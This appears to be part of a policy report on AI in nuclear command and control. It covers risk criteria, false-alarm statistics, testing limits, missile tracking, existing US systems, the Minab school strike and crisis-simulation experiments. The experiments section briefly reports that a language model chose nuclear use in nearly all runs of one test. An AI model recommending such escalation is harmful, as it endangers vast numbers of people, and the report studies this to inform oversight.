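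Lin says the six conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many of them a proposed use meets. Counting is simple, but it can mislead when one unmet condition matters more than the other five. It also misses some dangers. Software that finds an adversary's mobile missiles meets the conditions fairly well, at least in peacetime, because companies already use AI to recognize objects in satellite images, analysts have time to review the results, and NC3 would keep working without the software. Yet rivals consider it one of the most threatening uses of AI. Lin's six conditions cover harm from a country's own errors, while the threat to an adversary comes under the third principle.

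### Cost, time and reversibility

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a risk framework contrasts early warning with software that models how warheads age. The aging models run largely inside the Department of Energy and carry less operational risk, though a poorly secured model could leak technical data about the weapons. An error in early warning or decision support could affect a judgment about nuclear use within minutes, so its expected harm would be far greater even if both kinds of software were wrong equally often.

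The rating of a task can change with the time available. Lin compares choosing targets in advance, when planners can study each recommendation, with choosing them during an attack, when they cannot. Some countries have far less time than the American timetable allows. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But a person could hardly check an AI system's answer in that time.

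Having time to check an AI's answer is not enough if the person has nothing to check it against. In a chapter of the CSIS collection *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), Andrew Fishberg, a robotics researcher at MIT, gives the example of a barcode scanner. People read barcodes slowly and badly, but they easily notice when the item on the screen is not the one in their hand. A warning officer can only compare the answer with other sensor readings, and AI may have processed those too.

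Fishberg adds that people find it hard to stay alert when a machine rarely fails. Human supervision can therefore get worse as a system becomes more reliable. In 2003 the US Patriot air defense system shot down several friendly aircraft even though it had human operators in the loop, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

An error in launching a missile matters more than one in routing a message because no one can call back a missile, whereas software can resend a message that it sent along a broken path. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who formerly worked on strategic stability for the Joint Staff, describes an AI tool that would work around failures as message-routing software does, but during a nuclear strike. If a missile failed at launch, the tool would look for another that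 could hit the same target, check whether using it would leave a different target uncovered, and judge whether the swap was worthwhile. Long thinks such a tool might let a country deploy fewer weapons. But he places AI with the autonomy to redesign an attack in progress at the risky end of the spectrum, even if it needed the president's authorization first. Planners can discard a bad plan before anyone carries it out, but this tool would change the plan while missiles were being launched.

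Some decisions short of launch are also hard to reverse. A government that disperses its mobile launchers because of a mistaken AI assessment can order them back to base the next day, but by then its adversary may have seen them leave and raised its own alert level.

### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate warning system can produce alarms that are nearly always false if the event it is built to detect has a low base rate, meaning it rarely occurs. The following calculation uses illustrative figures, not data from a real system.

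Suppose that sensors record ambiguous events, such as flashes of heat, and that one in a million is an attack. The sensors detect 99% of attacks and raise one false alarm for every 10,000 harmless events. Out of 100 million events, 100 would be attacks, and the sensors would detect 99 of them. They would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so any single alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being an attack.

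In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

chance that an alarm is real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A second, independent sensor of equal quality would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only one of the 10,000 false ones, so an alarm from both sensors would be about 99% likely to be real. But a system that requires both to agree would miss about two attacks in 100 instead of one.

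The improvement depends on the sensors making unrelated mistakes. If the second sensor repeats only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms, both sensors report 100 false alarms along with the 98 real ones. The chance that an alarm from both is real then falls to just under half.

A maintenance program can have the same chance of being right. Suppose 5% of parts are about to fail, and the program detects 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 parts, it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags about 48.

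| Illustrative case | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, one sensor (100 million events) | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1% |
| Warning, two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Warning, two sensors with 1% of false alarms in common | 98 | 100 | Just under half |
| Maintenance (1,000 parts) | 45 | About 48 | About half |

In the last two rows, an alarm has about a 50% chance of being true. The maintenance crew responds by opening a panel, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary inspection. A president with the same odds would be deciding whether to fire nuclear weapons at a country that might not have attacked.

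China may be closer to the first row of the table. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) judge that China probably lacks dual phenomenology, which raises the risk of a false alarm. They think it will look for technical solutions, because political or regulatory safeguards could slow its response. They also find Chinese interest in combining data from different kinds of sensors, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. In the illustrative case, combining independent sensors would help much more than improving one. Even if AI made the single sensor's false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm would still be only about 50% likely to be real.

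The odds that an alarm is real also change with the political situation. Suppose that in a crisis one ambiguous event in 10,000 is an attack, instead of one in a million. An alarm from the original single sensor then has about a 50% chance of being real. Long suggests that AI could combine sensor data with intelligence about an adversary's readiness. That makes statistical sense, since an attack is more likely from a country that has prepared for one. But if an AI tool misreads an exercise as preparation for war, that mistake will make a later false alarm look more credible.

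### Training data and testing

Developers have plenty of data for some nuclear tasks. Long notes that supplying nuclear forces resembles civilian logistics and other military supply work, so developers can draw on extensive experience. But there have been only a few nuclear crises, so data on them is scarce. Su and colleagues write that this shortage pushes developers toward large language models for decision support. Such a model can draw on what people have written about the Cuban Missile Crisis, but it has no record of what would have happened if Kennedy had chosen differently.

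Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Civilian machine learning improved partly because researchers shared data and found each other's mistakes. Hruby and Miller expect military developers to lose some of this benefit, because they need specialized or classified data and get feedback more slowly. Hruby and Miller also warn that developers could build a misunderstanding of an adversary into a system's rules or data without noticing. A wrong assumption in a maintenance program would be exposed the next time a pump broke, but one about an adversary could go unnoticed for decades.

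Testing can partly make up for poor data, but it takes very many tests to show that an error rate is extremely low. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 puts the limit at about 3/*n*. A perfect record in 1,000 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an error.

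A computer can run three million simulated trials quickly, but the rule requires representative trials, meaning trials that resemble the events the system will face in use. If the simulation leaves out some unusual reflection of sunlight, a perfect score doesn't show how the system will handle it. No one can speed up trials that include people, either. If an officer spent one minute on each alarm, three million trials run day and night would take nearly six years.

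The same rule makes it hard to prove that two sensors are independent. In the example above, only one harmless event in 100 million would set off both sensors if they were independent, so a direct test would take 300 million events. Engineers would be more likely to measure each sensor's false alarm rate separately and multiply the two, but that assumes the independence they need to prove. They could instead check how often the second sensor also gives a false alarm when the first does. To show that this happens less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 false alarms from the first sensor, with none from the second on the same events. At one false alarm per 10,000 events, that would take about three million events.

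A maintenance depot can measure a program's error rate much more easily, because every inspection shows whether the program was right. If the program wrongly flags about 5% of sound parts, the depot could measure that rate to within about two percentage points by checking 500 sound parts. It could finish in weeks and repeat the test whenever the software changed.

Even perfect testing would leave some uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty about a detector's false alarm rate, which research can reduce, from the irreducible randomness in when a false alarm will occur. A system that averages one serious false alarm every 50 years could produce one during the worst week of a crisis.

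Mathematical proof could avoid the need for millions of trials. Fishberg argues that good average performance is not enough for NC3 and that leaders need assurances about a system's worst behavior. For certain kinds of AI problem, researchers are becoming able to prove that a system will never fail under normal operating conditions. But a proof needs an exact definition of failure. Engineers might be able to write one for software that must never send a message over an unencrypted link, though this is much harder for software that decides whether heat and radar signals indicate an attack.

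Participants in the 2026 roundtable described current AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A good score on one kind of event is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another, and passing a general test would not qualify a model for a nuclear task.

### Deception

These calculations all assume that errors happen by accident. An adversary who can study a system will look for inputs that make it fail, so a failure that would almost never happen by accident could happen when it does the most harm.

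An enemy's incentive to cause an error deliberately varies by task. An enemy might corrupt a maintenance program so that it overlooks failing parts, but the benefit would be slow and uncertain, and inspectors could discover the damage. Hiding a missile launch from a warning system would be far more useful. Faking a launch is usually a bad idea for a nuclear rival, since the victim might fire back at it, but a third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have more to gain. Warning software therefore has to resist attempts both to hide real attacks and to fake false ones. Making it more sensitive makes an attack harder to hide but easier to fake, and making it less sensitive does the reverse.

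Software that searches for hidden missiles faces the most persistent deception. The other side already protects its launchers with decoys and camouflage, and it would adapt them once it suspected that AI was examining the images. A detector that performed well on last year's photographs might miss a launcher disguised to fool it.

### Finding mobile missiles before launch

An accurate system can also make nuclear war more likely. The clearest example is using AI to search satellite and drone images for mobile missile launchers, because the country using it could then destroy the launchers before they fire.

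Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that better accuracy and surveillance are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) question Lieber and Press's assumption that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track mobile launchers in real time despite attempts to hide them. In 24 minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 16 kilometers. Machine learning could analyze the satellite images faster, but it would not provide images from between passes.

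Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green see a bigger obstacle in having to track all of a country's launchers, because finding most of them is not enough. As an illustration, if a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of locating each one, independently of the rest, the chance of locating all 100 at once is about 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of finding them all is only 37%. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker would also have to stop the victim from launching on warning and destroy its submarines at the same time.

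A disarming strike is therefore likely to remain very hard. But governments plan for what an adversary might be able to do, and a country with few weapons that could survive an attack has little room for error. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* calculates that after an American disarming strike, China would have only a small force left to retaliate with, both today and with the larger arsenal it might have in 2035. According to Su and colleagues, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared that technology for tracking mobile launchers, once mature, would threaten their ability to retaliate.

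Su and colleagues write that China or Russia could respond to American success at finding their missiles by adopting a policy of launching on warning. An American program that worked would then make errors in Chinese or Russian warning software more dangerous, because those countries would act on a false alarm more quickly.

Similar fears exist in the United States. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which says that AI and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines. The report recommends road-mobile missiles as a remedy, though better tracking could threaten those too.

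Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, write that emerging technologies might allow persistent tracking of submarines, launchers and bombers, but might also offer new ways to deceive an adversary and sturdier communications and warning. It is unclear whether these technologies will help more with finding nuclear forces or with hiding them. If they favor finding, even for a few years, a country that feels exposed may change its launch policy during that time.

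Much of this danger comes from getting the images quickly. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes a proposal to verify nuclear treaties by counting missiles in satellite images, but also warns about up-to-the-minute knowledge of where China's launchers are. A treaty inspector can work with last month's images, while an attacker needs to know where the launchers are now. The same recognition software could do both jobs, so a rating should reflect how quickly the results arrive and who receives them.

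### When AI would make warning safer

Long argues that analysts should compare AI with the existing warning system, which is itself imperfect. The processing of infrared and radar data at American warning centers is already highly automated. Long thinks AI could speed up the assessment. It might also raise a false alarm, but Long considers that risk "likely modest" compared with the risk from the present semi-automated process.

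This is the right comparison, though Long gives no error rates for either system. Take the illustrative case of two sensors that have 1% of their false alarms in common. If AI made the first sensor's false alarms ten times rarer and changed nothing else, the chance that a joint alarm was real would rise from just under half to about 91%. But if the military used the same AI model to interpret both sensors, and the share of false alarms they had in common rose from 1% to 10%, that chance would fall back to just under half. The warning that reached the president would then be no more trustworthy than before, even though both sensors would look better in separate tests.

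AI also has trouble with errors that look like attacks. Lin argues that a system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape that caused a false alarm in the United States in 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would have discovered the mistake.

The time AI could save is also limited. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams report about three minutes after the satellites detect the missiles, so faster analysis could save three minutes at most. That time would be valuable to the president, but the warning would still be unconfirmed, because no software can bring the missiles into the radars' view sooner. A panelist at the 2026 roundtable also pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, since diplomacy and other human channels move slowly. If AI saves three minutes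 and officials respond by deciding sooner, that benefit disappears.

AI could instead look for evidence that an alarm is false. An article in War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that finds compelling evidence of this kind and advises restraint. Since most alarms are false in peacetime, the advice would usually be right. When it was wrong, the harm would depend on the country's forces, as Lin's second principle suggests. The United States might lose its silo-based missiles but could still retaliate from submarines. A country whose weapons were all vulnerable could lose its entire deterrent, so its leaders would have more reason to ignore the advice. An attacker would also have a strong incentive to make a real strike look like a malfunction.

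Long's argument therefore holds for AI that reduces false alarms in real operation, does not make the two sensors' errors more alike, and gives any time it saves to the people checking the warning. The argument is weaker for a system that has been shown to work only in simulation, or one that would replace the separate judgments of satellite and radar crews with a single answer.

### Turning the criteria into a test

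The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in NC3 and warhead upkeep, which would make such judgments routine. STRATCOM would write it with the Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it with STRATCOM. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior officials who approve military requirements for nuclear weapons. The Council now has no members who specialize in AI.

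The assessment would examine three kinds of failure. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently presents false information, using data like that it would handle in service, some of it highly sensitive. They would observe whether operators still question the system when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the software and its users. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could affect escalation or deterrence.

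These tests address several of the criteria well, especially the human side of testing, which a laboratory score doesn't measure. But the proposal sets no pass mark. It mentions that tracking other countries' forces could start an arms race, yet describes no test that would measure this. An accurate missile-tracking program with alert operators and good security might therefore pass every test even if it risked starting an arms race.

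*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests that countries could commit to keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year. The paper takes this approach from civilian reactor safety. By 1986, American regulators had set a goal that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. The operator could choose how to meet it.

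Under the 3/*n* rule, confirming such a figure from experience would take about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan would use an event tree, which follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system produces false threat data once a year. Automatic checks miss one such error in 1,000, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders order a strike in one in 100 of the cases that reach them. Multiplying these gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, which is exactly the limit. But officers may be less careful because they know the data have passed the automatic checks. If they miss half the errors instead of one in 100, the risk rises to one in 200,000 per year.

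Saltini and Pan acknowledge that this method accounts poorly for human and organizational failures. Countries may find that they cannot measure the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. Saltini and Pan think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees by itself.

Any assessment also goes out of date when people start using a tool for something else. The organizers of the 2026 roundtable at the Federation of American Scientists recommend starting with uses such as maintenance and image sorting, but they worry about "function creep", in which a support tool gradually takes on a more sensitive job. They want agencies to require a new review, testing and authorization before that happens. An image-sorting program approved when analysts had a day to check its results would need to go through all three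 again before its output went to a warning center.

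## What AI already does in and around nuclear forces

The United States already uses AI close to its nuclear forces and, by some definitions, inside them. Rule-based programs help detect and track missiles. Most known uses of machine learning are alongside NC3, in intelligence, conventional targeting and equipment maintenance, though military officials want to bring it further into NC3.

The table lists American systems and projects that officials, companies or journalists have described in public. "In testing" includes software still in development at the date given. "Only announced" means officials have asked for a system or said they want one.

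| Task | System | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and maintenance | Predictive maintenance software | Estimates which parts will soon fail | In use in the US military, on unspecified equipment |
| Communications | AI message routing | Would pick the safest path for an order | Only announced (2025) |
| Decision support | US Strategic Command's tools | Would help staff prepare information and options faster | In testing (2024) |
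| Early warning | Launch detection and tracking software | Identifies missiles and calculates their paths | In use |
| Early warning | Pathfinder | Combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD | In use (2021) |
| Early warning | Northrop Grumman's track software | Separates real missile tracks from false ones | In testing (2024) |
| Early warning and missile defense | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Would turn sensor data and intelligence into alerts | Only announced (2026) |
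| Intelligence sorting and conventional targeting | Maven Smart System | Combines intelligence and recommends targets | In use |

### Maintenance

Predictive maintenance lets crews replace a part when it is likely to fail soon, instead of waiting for it to break or replacing it on a fixed schedule. Sensors record signs of wear, such as vibration and temperature. Developers match these readings with repair records, and an algorithm learns which patterns tended to come before a failure. The program then estimates the chance that a part will fail within, say, the next 100 flight hours, and the crew replaces the part if that chance is above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold prevents more failures in service but means that crews replace more sound parts.

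The US military already uses AI to help with maintenance and logistics, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), a report on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers. One panelist, Space Force Colonel Ryan Rose, suggested using similar tools on NC3 systems to plan upgrades and avoid unexpected interruptions. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the supporting jobs that AI already does in NC3. Neither source names a nuclear bomber, missile or submarine that the software covers.

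Such software could reach nuclear forces without anyone approving it as a nuclear system. TWZ notes that F-15Es and at least some F-35As and F-16s can carry nuclear bombs. These aircraft also fly conventional missions, so a tool bought for the whole fleet would cover the nuclear-capable aircraft too.

Predictive maintenance might work less well on purely nuclear equipment because an algorithm would have fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a part fails once in 5,000 flight hours and each aircraft flies 200 hours a year. A fleet of 500 fighters would produce about 20 failures a year. A fleet of 20 bombers, roughly the size of the B-2 force, would produce fewer than one. Missiles in silos would provide even less data on parts that operate only in flight.

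### Communications and decision support

At the same panel, Air Force Major General Ty Neuman said AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Neuman described a launch order traveling from the president to the crews while signals went in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. AI would find the fastest and most secure path, which Neuman said a human operator could not do. Neuman also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data were right. An operator could check that the order arrived as the president sent it, but could not check the AI's choice of path without being able to tell which paths are safe.

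General Cotton said in October 2024 that STRATCOM was developing AI tools to support leaders' decisions. A month later, in remarks also reported by TWZ, he said he would like to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. He thought AI could save time in processing intelligence and tracking the status of American forces. He also said that STRATCOM did not have, and would never have, a machine like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

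Cotton's example fits a slow crisis better than a missile attack. In Blair's timetable for launch under attack, the president hears prepared options within about ten minutes of the enemy launch, so there are no hours to save. In a slower crisis, drawing up options in minutes could give a president more time to think, but it could also remove hours in which staff would have found mistakes.

### Early warning

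*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning systems as semi-automated. These systems detect and track possible missiles, and human operators interpret the results. A radar measures an object's position several times in quick succession. Software joins the measurements into a track, fits a flight path to it, and calculates where the object came from and where it will land. Mishra and Reiner classify this software as rule-based.

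Software can also produce a false track, for instance by treating space debris as a missile. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software to reduce false tracks for the US Space Force. According to Agahi, the software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

Agahi doesn't say what share of false tracks the software removes or what share of real missiles' tracks it removes, and both figures are needed to judge it. Wrongly removing a real missile's track could be especially hard to notice, because operators can investigate an alarm but might never see a discarded track. Developers could avoid this by having the software label doubtful tracks and leave them on the screen, but that would save operators less work.

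NORAD's Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and other government sensors into one picture. This data used to stay in separate systems, so NORAD's staff could not see it all together. Mishra and Reiner say Pathfinder has let operators assess threats faster, but they rely on an article from March 2021 and give no error rates.

It is also unclear how much Pathfinder contributes to warning of a nuclear attack. Mishra and Reiner present it as an improvement to the early warning system for incoming nuclear weapons, but they do not say how many of the 300 sensors look for ballistic missiles, and NORAD also watches for aircraft. If Pathfinder does combine satellite and radar reports of missiles, its display should still show them separately. Otherwise, watch officers might not realize that only one type of sensor had detected an attack.

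The most ambitious of these warning projects is only a request for bids. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Companies had until September 24, 2026, to respond to its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software would have to distinguish objects flying close together, attribute events to particular countries or weapons, and display results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two.

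Some of the requirements would help people check the results. The software must show its reasoning, score its confidence and record where its data came from. But it must also send results directly to other machines, and its alerts must support "automated workflows" as well as ones with a human in or on the loop. Bidders must provide documentation so the government can evaluate their models and test data. A demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative test cases counts in a bidder's favor but is not a listed requirement.

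The notice does not mention nuclear weapons. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the project as a tool for missile defense, where operators must quickly decide how to use a small stock of expensive interceptors. Agahi presents it as an example of AI that could help nuclear early warning. The software could do both jobs, but the case for automation is much stronger in missile defense, where a false alarm might waste an interceptor. The same alarm at NORAD could bring the president onto a conference call about launching nuclear weapons.

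### Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known use of AI for sorting intelligence. It began in 2017 and uses computer vision to recognize objects in images. The Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets.

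The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, showed the scale at which Maven can operate. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. These figures do not show how many of the targets Maven found and how many planners had already listed.

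Published accuracy figures are scarce and poorly documented. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*, from the Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército, an Argentine army engineering school, cites unnamed specialists who say Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. This estimate is a poor guide to Maven's current performance because it comes with no date or test conditions, and computer vision has improved quickly.

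Fast strikes did not bring a clear victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military success. He also warned that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target.

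### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing 157 people, including 123 children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by November 26, so most of what the public knows about AI's role in the strike comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists.

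These accounts agree most closely on the possible role of outdated intelligence. A person briefed on a preliminary US assessment told CBS News that old intelligence might have wrongly identified the area as part of an Iranian military installation. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. TRT World, citing the New York Times, reported that investigators believed officers at US Central Command had produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

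The most specific account of AI's role is Bloomberg's, as reported in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

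The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are both right, staff trusted the software's recommendation but ignored alerts about the data behind it.

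No published finding shows that AI caused the strike. A planner relying on the same outdated record could have chosen the same building without AI. Maven may have made the mistake more likely to go unnoticed by shortening review and giving staff unwarranted confidence. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error if it simply copied existing military practice.

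After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI this way could be sensible, since a program that compared old records with recent images might find a school where the records showed a barracks, but the finding would help only if staff acted on it.

Minab weakens one of the main reasons for considering AI safer in intelligence sorting than in early warning, which is that analysts have time to check its output. The United States chose when to start the war, and the school was a fixed building that planners could have examined in advance. If the reports are right, they had time to check but did not. A nuclear planning staff could also skip the check when it updates a target list in peacetime.

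Maven's output could also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Shanahan cites its computer vision models as an example of a seemingly unrelated tool that can amplify other inputs to those decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) argues that the kind of AI used in Iran is moving into operations "left of launch", meaning cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes that stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. A country could carry out such operations with conventional forces alone, without changing its own NC3. But if the target were a nuclear missile, a mistaken AI assessment could start a nuclear crisis.

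### Russia, China, Britain and France

Outsiders know much less about the other nuclear powers. Saltini found interest in AI in all four countries, but that does not prove that any of them has built or installed a system. Russia's Perimeter is so old that engineers today might not call it AI.

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps its own on submarines and aircraft. Neither has silo-based missiles that it could lose by waiting to launch, so both have less reason than the United States or Russia to speed up warning with AI. These incentives are only indirect evidence of how the two countries use AI, and they don't show what software either one uses.

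A Federation of American Scientists workshop in 2025 held a separate discussion on China with two academic experts on its nuclear and AI policy. The prevailing view was that China is moving toward "intelligent warfare" under an increasingly centralized command, though participants had little public information to go on. They divided Chinese opinion on AI into four camps: concerned, optimistic, willing to accept risk and resistant to risk. President Xi Jinping might not share the Chinese military's favorable view of AI. He has concentrated power in his own hands, so a greater role for AI would require him to trust its judgments.

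This lack of information is itself dangerous. Participants said that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing AI for nuclear use. They feared that a government might wrongly assume the worst, for instance that its rival had connected early warning directly to automated launch, and escalate a crisis as a result.

### Is AI already in NC3?

Experts seem to contradict each other about what AI already does in nuclear forces, even for the United States. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal NC2 procedures. Seven months earlier, participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop had broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of both, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

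Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of AI. The workshop summary uses a US government commission's broad definition, under which AI is a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally required human intelligence. This includes rule-based software, and the summary's example of AI in use is "classic" software that combines warning data from several command centers. The summary says only that the United States is "likely exploring" some uses of machine learning. Shanahan does not define AI, but his article is mainly about opaque models, language models and agents. He is unlikely to have overlooked decades of automation in missile warning, so he probably does not count it as AI.

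The workshop's documents do not all define AI the same way. In a paper that participants read beforehand, Wolfsthal and his colleague Oliver Stephenson wrote that "AI" in discussions of NC3 generally means machine learning rather than traditional rule-based systems. Under that definition, the summary's main example would not count as AI.

How much AI is already in NC3 also depends on where one draws its boundary. Shanahan separates NC3 from "adjacent" systems, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and their networks, and considers the spread of AI into these almost certain. Wolfsthal and Stephenson wrote that the US military had used narrow AI tools for years to process signals intelligence and early warning data, both inside and outside the NC3 process. Someone who treats signals intelligence as adjacent would count fewer of these tools as AI in NC3. The boundary is hard to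 draw because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them.

The following table shows how the answer for the United States changes with the two definitions.

| Definition of AI | NC3 only | NC3 and adjacent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Includes rule-based software | Yes: missile detection and tracking | Yes |
| Machine learning only | Unconfirmed: Pathfinder is the closest known candidate | Yes: Maven |

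Shanahan's statement was about what states intend as well as what they have installed, so definitions do not fully explain it. Neuman had already said that AI must be part of the next NC3 system. STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". That wording supports the view that adoption had not gone far, but it is also evidence of an intention to adopt AI, so Shanahan's claim is more convincing about systems in service than about plans.

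Old equipment may explain why the plans have not gone further. Workshop participants said much of American NC3 was too outdated to run modern AI. They saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs while engineers are still designing the replacements.

### What peacetime use cannot test

Years of reliable service would be weak evidence of how a system would perform in a nuclear crisis. In peacetime, every alarm of a nuclear attack is false, so the record can be used to estimate how often a warning system raises false alarms, but not how often it would detect a real attack. Test launches provide some evidence of detection, but they usually involve one missile or a few, and no enemy is jamming the sensors or trying to deceive the software.

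Even the false alarm rate might change in a crisis. An adversary might move its launchers, put bombers in the air and hold exercises all at once, producing combinations of signals new to the software. The people checking the alarms would be more tired and more likely to expect an attack. Shanahan considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

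The war in Iran tested Maven under real pressure, but only in conventional targeting against a country without nuclear weapons. The military could also examine what it had hit and correct its methods before the next strike. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Checking after a mistaken nuclear launch could not prevent the damage.

Nuclear crises are also too rare to provide a useful track record. By the formula used earlier for testing, a system that came through five crises without a serious error could still have a failure rate as high as 45% per crisis, at 95% confidence. Even that calculation assumes the system stayed the same throughout, but developers would probably have updated the software between crises.

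## Experiments on AI advice in crises

Researchers simulate nuclear crises to study how AI might affect decisions. In some experiments, people choose whether to follow an AI's recommendation. In others, a language model plays a country's leader or advises one. The people in these experiments do not follow AI blindly, but they do not reliably catch its mistakes. The models' choices depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in one test and nearly always did in another.

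### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested aircraft identification, a task quite different from nuclear command. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practiced on five pictures and then judged ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After most answers, they received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had completed testing, and whether the suggestion was correct.

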